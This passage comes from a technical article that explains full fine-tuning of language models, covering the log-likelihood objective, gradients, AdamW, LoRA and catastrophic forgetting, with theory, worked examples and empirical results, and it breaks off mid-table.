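# Full fine-tuning of language models on target outputs, and what it does to their general capabilities

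## The training objective and how it changes the weights

Full fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task. The trainer collects inputs, pairs each with the output the model should give, and continues training until those outputs become more probable. This can change every weight in the network, often billions of them. It is the simplest way to teach a model something specific, such as translating, answering in a fixed format or following instructions in general. Many researchers report that fine-tuned models get worse at tasks the training data didn't cover, but they disagree about the cause. Some attribute the decline to the objective itself, while others attribute it to the way people usually apply it, with too high a learning rate, narrow data or a poor choice of final model.

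A language model takes some text, called the context, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the context "So long and thanks for", after which a model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

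Pretraining trains a language model on a very large body of text. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting text well takes knowledge as well as grammar. A model that gives high probability to the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" has learned some arithmetic, and one that correctly completes a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf. The same set of weights stores all of this, so later training on anything can disturb it.

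### The objective

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wrote down the objective of full fine-tuning on the way to proposing a cheaper alternative:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here Φ stands for all the weights, Z for the dataset, x for an input and y for its target output. The token at position t of y is y_t, and the output tokens before it are y_{<t}. Training begins at Φ₀, the weights of the starting model, which may be only pretrained or already taught to follow instructions. It ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀.

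The inner sum is the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole output. By the chain rule, that probability is the product of each token's probability given the input and the tokens before it, so its log is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Suppose a model is given "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Charles", then 0.9 to "Darwin" after "Charles". The two-token answer has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the logs, −0.69 and −0.11, add up to −0.80, the log of 0.45. This sum is the conditional log-likelihood of the output, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training that maximises it over input–output pairs. Full fine-tuning is SFT in which every weight can change.

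Logs also keep the numbers usable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of a 32,000-token vocabulary. A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would give each token a probability of 0.00003125. A sequence of a hundred such tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but the sum of their logs is about −1,037, which is easy to represent. In practice, trainers flip the sign and minimise the negative log-likelihood, which they call the loss. Up to a constant, this is the same as minimising a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and some of the theory of forgetting depends on this equivalence.

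The formula has no term for the model's other abilities. It includes no inputs outside the fine-tuning data, and the starting weights only determine where optimization starts. Fine-tuning therefore preserves an old ability only if the new examples happen to support it or the weights don't move far enough to break it.

### Reference prefixes and masked prompts

Each term in the sum conditions on the earlier tokens of the target output, even where the model would have written something else. This is usually called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that it follows directly from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, because the probability of an output involves only that output's prefixes. Teacher forcing also saves computation, since the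 whole target is available in advance and a transformer can compute the loss at every position in one pass. Generating its own prefix would take one pass per token.

During fine-tuning the model continues from the target's tokens, but in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a sharper version of the problem, which Bachmann and Nagarajan identified in 2024. When the prefix already contains the first steps of a route, the later steps are easy to predict, so the model can remove most of the loss without learning to plan. The first step, which is the only hard choice, then receives too little training signal. *Generalization in Generation* is less critical of the objective, and treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise on some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated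 one.

How much a model forgets depends as much on the source of the text as on the mismatch. Target outputs are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they are written by people or another model. Ordinary SFT uses off-policy outputs, which can contain many tokens to which the starting model assigns low probability.

Trainers usually leave the prompt out of the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this as a multiplier on each token's log-probability, equal to 1 for tokens in the target and 0 for all others. The model still reads the prompt, and the gradient still passes through the computations on the prompt tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict those tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), trainers exclude the prompt because a loss on it wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise it. For conversations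 with several turns, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common options, which are to count only the last assistant turn or to count every assistant turn and mask only the user's.

Full masking is conventional but not always best. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight on prompt tokens for data with short outputs. They found that a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while a weight near 1 helped on long generation. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the usual loss, with weight 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response, as one of a family of losses and warns that it may cause overfitting to common response patterns. Differences in masking can also confound comparisons between training datasets. *MathShikkha*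 (2026) therefore uses the same mask when comparing training on bare answers with training on worked solutions to Bangla maths problems.

### The gradient on one token

Just before it outputs probabilities, the model computes one unbounded score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For a target token y the loss at that position is therefore

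$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is −1 if k is the target and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. Together:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

where q is the one-hot target, a distribution with 1 on the target token and 0 everywhere else. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches the same expression by the chain rule. The gradient on the logits is what the model predicted minus what the data contained.

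For example, a model with a three-word vocabulary might read "The room wasn't just big, it was" and give a probability of 0.7 to "huge", 0.2 to "enormous" and 0.1 to "vast". If the next word in the training text is "vast", the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The gradient with respect to the logits is 0.7 for "huge", 0.2 for "enormous" and −0.9 for "vast". A gradient descent step of size one, applied directly to the logits, subtracts this gradient, which lowers the logit of "huge" by 0.7 and that of "enormous" by 0.2, and raises that of "vast" by 0.9. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32.

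"Huge" loses the most probability, in line with the observation in *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) that the gradient on each wrong token is proportional to the probability the model gave it. "Enormous" rises from 0.20 to 0.22 even though its logit fell, because its logit fell by less than that of "huge" and the probabilities have to sum to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) attributes the suppression of competing tokens to this constraint alone, since cross-entropy (the general name for this kind of loss) applies no separate penalty to them. That is right for the competitors taken together, whose total probability drops from 0.9 to 0.68, but an individual competitor can gain.

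Suppose the training text had "huge" instead, the word to which the model already gave the highest probability. The loss is 0.36 and the gradient is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, about a third as long as before. The same step raises the probability of "huge" from 0.7 to 0.79. Tokens with low probability produce larger corrections than those with high probability, so a dataset written in an unfamiliar style can produce large gradients even where its content is familiar.

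The correction also never quite reaches zero, because that would require the target's probability to be exactly 1, which a softmax over finite logits cannot produce. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that the one-hot target treats the observed token as the only correct continuation when there are usually several. "Huge" was a good word for the room, but the loss counts it as an error, and repeated passes over the example would keep lowering its probability.

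### From the logits to every weight

No one adjusts logits directly. They are the product of a long computation, and backpropagation carries the gradient back through it, one layer at a time. For any single weight θ the result is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}$$

so the prediction error on each token, multiplied by that weight's influence on the token's logit, sets the correction. In full fine-tuning nearly every weight in the network receives one.

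Updating the last layer on one example also changes the model's outputs in other contexts. Each vocabulary token k has a row of weights w_k in that layer, and its logit is the dot product of w_k with a vector h that summarises the context. The gradient on the row is (p_k − q_k)h. A plain gradient step with learning rate η (the number that scales each update) therefore changes the logit of token k in a different context, with summary vector h′, by −η(p_k − q_k)(h·h′). For "vast" in the example, the change is +0.9η(h·h′). The word becomes more likely in any context whose vector points in a similar direction to h, and its logit stays the same only if the two vectors are perpendicular. This is how the model generalises from its examples, and also how training on one kind of text interferes with another.

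In practice trainers average the gradient over a batch of examples and pass it to an optimizer, most often AdamW. For each weight AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. It divides the one by the square root of the other:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

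The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. If every gradient were ten times larger, m and √v would both grow tenfold, so the update would barely change. When successive gradients are similar, each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large or small the loss is. Training with AdamW on data that the starting model already predicts well therefore does not guarantee small weight changes, and the learning rate controls how far the weights move more directly than the loss does. Weight decay, the λθ term, does not protect old abilities either, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

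According to Lambert, fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining, but typically with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower. OLMo 2, an open model, was pretrained with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fine-tuned with 1 × 10⁻⁵. Its successor, Olmo 3, used a higher fine-tuning rate of between 5 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, partly because several examples were packed into each training sequence, which put more useful tokens in each batch and made the gradient less noisy. Fine-tuning batches are generally much smaller than pretraining batches. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 used pretraining batches of 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens per batch, and fine-tuning batches of 256 prompts.

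One pass over the dataset is an epoch. A million examples in batches of 256 make about 3,900 steps. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step would travel 0.039. At OLMo 2's pretraining rate, it would travel about 1.2. Most weights move far less, since gradients from different batches partly cancel and trainers usually lower the rate during the run, but the thirtyfold gap between the two rates remains. Extra epochs also add distance. Lambert notes that teams often try several learning rates and keep the checkpoint that scores best on held-out evaluations. Teams choose those evaluations, and a team that tests only the new task (the task or domain the fine-tuning data teach) may well pick a model that has lost a good deal of ability on other tasks.

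### Memory cost and LoRA

The main difficulty in updating every weight is the memory it requires. *ZeRO* (2019) gave a breakdown, which much later work follows, for mixed-precision training, where the main computations use 16-bit numbers and the optimizer uses 32-bit. Each weight needs 2 bytes for its 16-bit copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages, for a total of 16 bytes. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB, plus memory for activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation has to keep. Storing only the 16-bit weights takes 14 GB.

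*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure, but this is a convention, and the count varies with the set-up. *BAdam* (2024) counts 18 bytes per weight because it holds the gradient in 32 bits. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 10 for AdamW with both running averages in 16 bits, but leaves out the 16-bit working copy of the weights. *FP8-LM* (2023) reduces the count to 6 with an optimizer built around 8-bit numbers. For 7 billion weights, these counts range from 42 GB to 126 GB.

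LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this memory use. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and add to it a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, for a small rank r. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the first step. Training uses the same sum of log-probabilities as before but updates only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and with a rank of 4 on two of the attention matrices they shrank the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Their 1.2 TB comes to about 7 bytes per weight, well under the 16-byte convention. As r rises towards the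 full rank of the matrices, LoRA approaches the expressiveness of full fine-tuning. Whether a low rank also limits forgetting is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### From ULMFiT to instruction tuning

Two systems from 2018 made pretraining followed by fine-tuning standard in language processing. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT adapted a pretrained recurrent network to classify text. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) lists ULMFiT's precautions against forgetting: lower learning rates for the layers that hold general features, gradual unfreezing of layers from the top down, and a learning rate that rises quickly and then falls slowly. OpenAI fine-tuned all the weights of its first GPT, a transformer, for each task, adding little more than a small output layer.

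At that stage, a model was fine-tuned for one task, and few people minded if a sentiment classifier could no longer do anything else. Lambert describes how researchers then began to recast many tasks as text in, text out, in projects such as T5, FLAN and T0, and to train one model on all of them at once. Instruction tuning kept the same objective. Zeng and Huang note that it differs from other SFT only in its data, which pair instructions with responses. But its purpose was to produce a general assistant, so losing other capabilities mattered much more.

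SFT remains part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, on roughly 10,000 SFT examples, then used reinforcement learning on human preferences. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples. DeepSeek used SFT twice to build its reasoning model R1, first on more than 100,000 reasoning samples to prepare for reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning problems, to broaden the model's abilities. According to Lambert, several recipes from 2026 still begin with general SFT, then train specialist models with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and merge their skills into one model. The usual reason for putting SFT first is that without it, reinforcement learning may get no reliable signal to start from, or may produce reasoning that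 no one can read (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*).

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of prior capabilities (what the starting model could do outside the new task) caused by training on something new. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits its discovery to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989 and to Roger Ratcliff soon afterwards. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve a two. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first,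 but gradually.

McCloskey and Cohen tried a different learning rate, more hidden units and freezing some of the connections. None of these solved the problem, but training on old and new material together did. This early work already raised the question of whether better settings are enough or whether training has to include the old data, although such a small network is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

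French thought catastrophic interference came mainly from overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new patterns. The h·h′ term in the last-layer update is a simple instance of that overlap. His review also reports McRae and Hetherington's finding that, in domains with a lot of internal structure, the interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. A pretrained language model looks like an extreme case of such prior training, so it should be fairly well protected. But Rofin and colleagues saw some loss of general ability in all four one-billion-weight models they fine-tuned on conversational data.

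Researchers measure forgetting in language models in two main ways. The first is to check how far the loss has risen on text unlike the fine-tuning data, ideally a held-out sample of the pretraining text. Rofin and colleagues use this measure in their formal definition, under which a model has forgotten catastrophically if fine-tuning lowers its loss on the fine-tuning data but leaves its loss on other data much higher than the starting model's. They don't specify how much higher. The second is to look for a drop in accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Rofin and colleagues also do this, using a score over six tests of general ability.

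Loss changes with every small shift in probability, while accuracy changes only when the model's chosen answer changes. A rise in loss of 0.1 per token means that the model now gives each token about 10% less probability on average. In the example of the room, one step towards "vast" more than doubles the loss on "huge", from 0.36 to 0.78, but "huge" is still the most probable word, so a test that took the model's top choice would record no change. A benchmark score can also fall while the model's knowledge is intact, for example when the model has learned to reply in a new format and the scoring script no longer finds the answer.

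Neither measure shows how thoroughly a network has lost what it learned. Early researchers used a third measure for that, which Robert French calls "savings". They retrained the network on the old material and measured how long it took to recover. Networks that seemed to have forgotten the material completely often relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases in which they did not.

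## What theory predicts about forgetting

Some facts about forgetting follow from the objective alone and hold for any model. Others hold only under assumptions, such as a tiny learning rate or a linear model. A model with two weights can illustrate nearly all of these facts.

### A KL divergence on the training inputs

Suppose the target outputs for an input x come from a distribution q(y | x), and a model with weights θ gives them probability p_θ(y | x). Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the expected SFT loss on x as

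$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(q)$$

The divergence is Σ q log(q/p_θ), and H(q) = −Σ q log q is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the target outputs are. Adding the two cancels the q log q terms and leaves the loss. H(q) does not depend on the weights, so maximising conditional log-likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. Researchers call the divergence in this order, with the data first, the forward KL.

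Suppose half the training texts continued "The room wasn't just big, it was" with "huge" and half with "vast", and the model gave these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. The average loss on that word would be 1.33 nats. Of that, 0.69 is entropy, which no model could remove, and 0.64 is the model's divergence from the texts' distribution.

This identity is exact for every architecture and optimizer. But the full training loss averages the divergence over only the training inputs, so two models that agree on those inputs have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other input.

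A model with two weights shows that the fine-tuning loss does not determine how much the model forgets. The model predicts the number w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss for a target y is ½(w·x − y)², which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with unit variance, up to a constant. It has already learned an old task with one example, the input a = (1, 0) with target 1, and its weights are (1, 0). The new task is the input b = (0.6, 0.8) with target 1.6. Every point on the line 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.6 fits the new task perfectly, so the fine-tuning loss is zero at both (1, 1.25) and (1.6, 0.8). On the old input, the weights (1, 1.25) still give 1, but (1.6, 0.8) give 1.6.

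*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2016) argues that large networks have so many weights that there is probably a solution to the new task close to the solution for the old one. If so, forgetting depends on which solution training finds.

### How a step on one example affects another

At the old weights, the two-weight model predicts 0.6 for b, an error of 1. With learning rate η = 1, a gradient step adds η × 1 × b to the weights and moves them to (1.6, 0.8), the solution with forgetting. This changes the prediction on the old input a by η × 1 × (a·b) = 0.6. The change would be zero if a and b were perpendicular. In a linear model, the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights is the input, so a·b is also the inner product of the two predictions' gradients.

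For any differentiable model, a small enough gradient step on a new example changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

When the inner product is positive, the step lowers both losses. When it is negative, the model gets better at the new example and worse at the old one.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect into parts for models that output probabilities. If the model takes one step on an example (x_u, y_u), its log-probabilities on another input x_o change by

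$$\Delta \log p(\cdot\mid x_o) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

G is the prediction error on the training example, p − q, as in the gradient on the logits. K contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits on the two inputs, taken over all the weights. It measures how similar the inputs are for the model under its current weights, and researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel. If training changed only the last layer, K would be the h·h′ from the last-layer update times the identity matrix. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x_o.

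In the earlier example of a step towards "vast", G was 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a second context for which h·h′ is 0.5, that step changes the logits of "huge", "enormous" and "vast" in the second context by −0.035, −0.010 and +0.045. If the model gave "huge" a probability of 90% there and the other two words 5% each, the weighted average of these changes is about −0.030. After A subtracts this average, "huge" loses about 0.5% of its probability and "vast" gains about 8%, rising from 0.050 to 0.054. One step hardly affects a confident prediction, but thousands of steps in the same direction can make another word the most likely.

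The full derivation is in Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). It assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, bounded gradients and a learning rate small enough for the η² term to be negligible. For language models, it sums the effect over every pair of training token and observed token, which is possible because teacher forcing fixes the prefixes. Adding up the steps of a whole run also requires K to stay roughly stable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), K stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks trained with small learning rates. Ren needs only the ranking of influences to stay stable, and found that it did for most of training in a network that classified handwritten digits. Learning an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, but had almost no effect on how it read a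 0.

Ren also tested the account on language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. For 500 of the training prompts, he tracked the probability of the target response and of several alternatives. Rephrasings of the target became more probable at first and less probable later, while scrambled versions became steadily less probable. This fits the decomposition, in which responses similar to the target rise with it until the error G shrinks. After that, the dominant effect is that probabilities must sum to one, which pushes these responses down. All these responses were to training prompts, though, so the experiment supports the mechanism but didn't measure any loss of unrelated abilities. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same mechanism could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from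 the answer to another.

### Distance and curvature

The first-order formula has an odd consequence in the two-weight model. The old loss was zero before the step, and so was its gradient, so the formula predicts no change in the old loss. Yet the old prediction moved by 0.6, and the old loss rose to ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. To capture this damage, the expansion needs its second-order term. If fine-tuning moves the weights by δ from their starting values θ₀, then

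$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where g is the gradient of the old loss at θ₀ and H, the Hessian, is its matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum g is zero, and the damage is half the squared displacement times the curvature in the direction of the move. A displacement of 0.1 costs 0.005 where the curvature is 1, and 0.5 where it is 100. As rises in loss per token, these would lower the model's average probability for each token of old text by about 0.5% and 39% respectively. Doubling the displacement would quadruple the cost.

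The total distance the weights move therefore predicts forgetting poorly. In the two-weight model, the old loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second. The solution that causes forgetting is a distance of 1 from the starting weights. The other solution is farther away, at 1.25, but causes no forgetting because it moves only the second weight. The largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, determines the worst-case forgetting for a given distance. This is one reason to expect the learning rate and the starting model's sharpness to jointly affect forgetting.

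A pretrained language model is unlikely to be exactly at a minimum, since developers stop pretraining while the loss can still fall. The first-order term gᵀδ then remains and can have either sign, so fine-tuning may lower the old loss, at least at first. If the gradient along the move were 0.5, a displacement of 0.1 would change the old loss by 0.05 up or down, ten times the second-order increase at curvature 1. Even if the average loss is at a minimum, first-order terms can remain for individual abilities, because the gradients for, say, arithmetic and French may be large but cancel out. A small update can then improve one ability and damage the other. For large displacements, the quadratic approximation may fail.

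### Elastic weight consolidation

The curvature argument suggests a remedy, which is to let weights move freely where the old loss is flat and hold them back where it is steep. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at DeepMind, turned this into a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on an old task, they add a penalty to the loss on the new one:

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$$

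Here δ_i is how far weight i has moved from its value at the end of the old task. In effect, a spring pulls each weight back to that value. The spring's stiffness, F_i, is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and λ sets the importance of the old task. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives, but computing it requires only first derivatives.

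Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the log-probability of the weights given both datasets is the log-likelihood of the new data plus the log-probability of the weights given the old data. The second term contains all the information from the old data, but it is intractable. They approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix to set the precision for each weight. The log of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value.

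In the two-weight model, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. For any positive λ, the penalised loss is lowest at (1, 1.25), the solution that keeps the old answer. A penalty that treated both weights equally would do worse. At λ = 1, the loss would be lowest at (1.3, 0.4), which is halfway to the new answer and has half the forgetting.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw much the same in a network trained on a series of digit-classification tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC did well on both old and new tasks. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. With plain gradient descent, the total score stayed below 1, where 10 means at least human level on every game. Agents with EWC learned several games,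 although they also had a memory buffer for each game and a few game-specific weights.

How well EWC works depends on its approximations. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the penalty with the full Fisher matrix, ½δᵀFδ, and notes that using only the diagonal of F is a common approximation. The two-weight example works perfectly only because the old input lies along an axis. If the old input had been (0.6, 0.8), moving the weights along (0.8, −0.6) would leave the old prediction unchanged, but the diagonal penalty would still penalize the move. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that Huszár questioned in 2018 whether the penalty suits longer sequences of tasks. For a language model, EWC also needs a copy of the old weights, a Fisher value for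 each weight and some text that resembles the old data.

### Sequences of linear regression tasks

Researchers can prove how much a linear model forgets when it is trained on tasks in sequence. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a model that learns regression tasks one at a time, each to convergence, with no access to earlier data and no protection against forgetting. They assume that each task leaves some directions in weight space undetermined and that a single set of weights, w*, solves every task. Forgetting therefore cannot come from conflicting tasks or a shortage of capacity.

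For each task, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest to where it started. Geometrically, it projects the current weights onto the set of solutions to the new task:

$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*)$$

where P_t is the projection for task t. A projection never increases distance, so every task leaves the weights at least as close to w* as before. In the two-weight example, w* is (1, 1.25), and learning the new task cuts the distance to it from 1.25 to 0.75. But the error on the old task still rises from 0 to 0.6. A model can move towards a solution of everything and forget on the way.

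For two tasks learned once each, Evron and colleagues proved that no forgetting occurs, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the tasks' input spaces is 0 or 90 degrees. If each task has a single input, the two inputs must be parallel or perpendicular. Between these angles, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to cos²θ sin²θ, which peaks at 45 degrees. Moderately similar tasks interfere most because perpendicular tasks don't interact and parallel ones have the same solution. If the model alternates between the tasks many times, the angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks towards zero, because alternating between nearly parallel tasks reduces the error very slowly.

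If an adversary chooses the tasks and the model trains on each one once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to its maximum as the sequence grows. This can happen even when every update is small. In the construction that proves it, consecutive tasks are similar, so each one changes the weights only slightly, but the changes add up, and the solutions to the last task end up nearly perpendicular to those of most earlier tasks.

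Repetition prevents this outcome. For T tasks repeated in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues showed that forgetting is at most T²/√k after k rounds of training, each on one task. For tasks drawn at random, their bound was proportional to d/k, where d is the number of weights. That bound is weak for a model with billions of weights, but Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on d in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They showed that learning one of these tasks to convergence is equivalent to a single gradient step on a modified objective, and used this to prove a bound of order 1/k^{1/4}. They also proved that random order prevents the same outcome without repetition, provided the sequence is long.

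Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, obtain a bound on forgetting that shrinks as 1/k after k rounds of tasks drawn at random. They credit Michał Dereziński and Xiaoyu Dong with the first proof of this optimal rate, earlier in 2026, and give a simpler proof that covers more step sizes. Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.0001, compared with 0.1 under the 2025 result. No general bound can improve on 1/k by more than a constant factor, because Evron and colleagues had constructed tasks that are forgotten at that rate.

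Fine-tuning a language model usually resembles training on two tasks in a fixed order, with pretraining first and no return to the old data. In that case, the theory guarantees little forgetting only when the angles between the tasks are favourable. The more reassuring results assume repeated or random orders, so they don't apply to the usual kind of fine-tuning. They are better used as an argument for replay, which mixes old data into fine-tuning.

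### Transformers trained with Adam

The KL identity applies to transformers unchanged, but the gradient formula assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam can reverse its prediction. Suppose the gradient of the old loss is (1, −2) and that of the new loss is (3, 1). Their inner product is 1, so a small plain step lowers both losses. Adam's first step moves each weight by about η regardless of the size of its gradient, so the step follows (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with the old gradient is −1, so a small Adam step raises the old loss. Ren acknowledges that the decomposition has no equivalent of momentum and suggests extending it to optimizers such as Adam.

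The projection argument also fails for Adam, which does not generally converge to the nearest solution. In the two-weight model, Adam without weight decay would move both weights equally and could settle at about (1.71, 0.71), with an error of 0.71 on the old task instead of 0.6. With other inputs, it could forget less than gradient descent. The linear theorems do not determine whether Adam forgets more or less than gradient descent in a language model.

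Evron and colleagues point out that their linear results carry over to deep networks whose kernel K stays fixed during training. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for ordinary fine-tuning of transformers. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) drops it and analyses networks of any depth with all layers trained. But the analysis requires homogeneity, meaning that scaling all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Standard transformers lack this property because larger weights also change how attention is distributed.

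Curvature raises a similar difficulty. Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that sharpness in language models evolves as it does under gradient descent, because developers train these models with noisy batches, usually in a single pass, and with optimizers that already adjust for curvature. The second-order expansion still describes a small displacement from any optimizer, but predicting forgetting with it requires knowing the direction of the displacement and the curvature of the old loss in that direction.

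## Experiments on data, model size and replay of old data

Existing theory does not predict how much a transformer trained with Adam will forget. Researchers measure this by varying the fine-tuning data or the model size while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. They can then attribute a difference in forgetting to the factor they varied, and varying it in steps shows how forgetting changes with it. Such studies can take hundreds of runs, so most of the models are small, and the results are much weaker evidence about how the largest instruction-tuned models behave.

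### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five tasks, one after another. The tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Their main models had 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights and came from BLOOMZ, a multilingual family already tuned to follow instructions. They trained all sizes for three epochs at the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵.

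General abilities fell at every size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the relative drop, averaged over the five stages, was 9.5% for the smallest model and 18.4% for the largest. Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models forget more, at least in this range. The scores before the first task and after the last suggest a different reading:

| BLOOMZ weights | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
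|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
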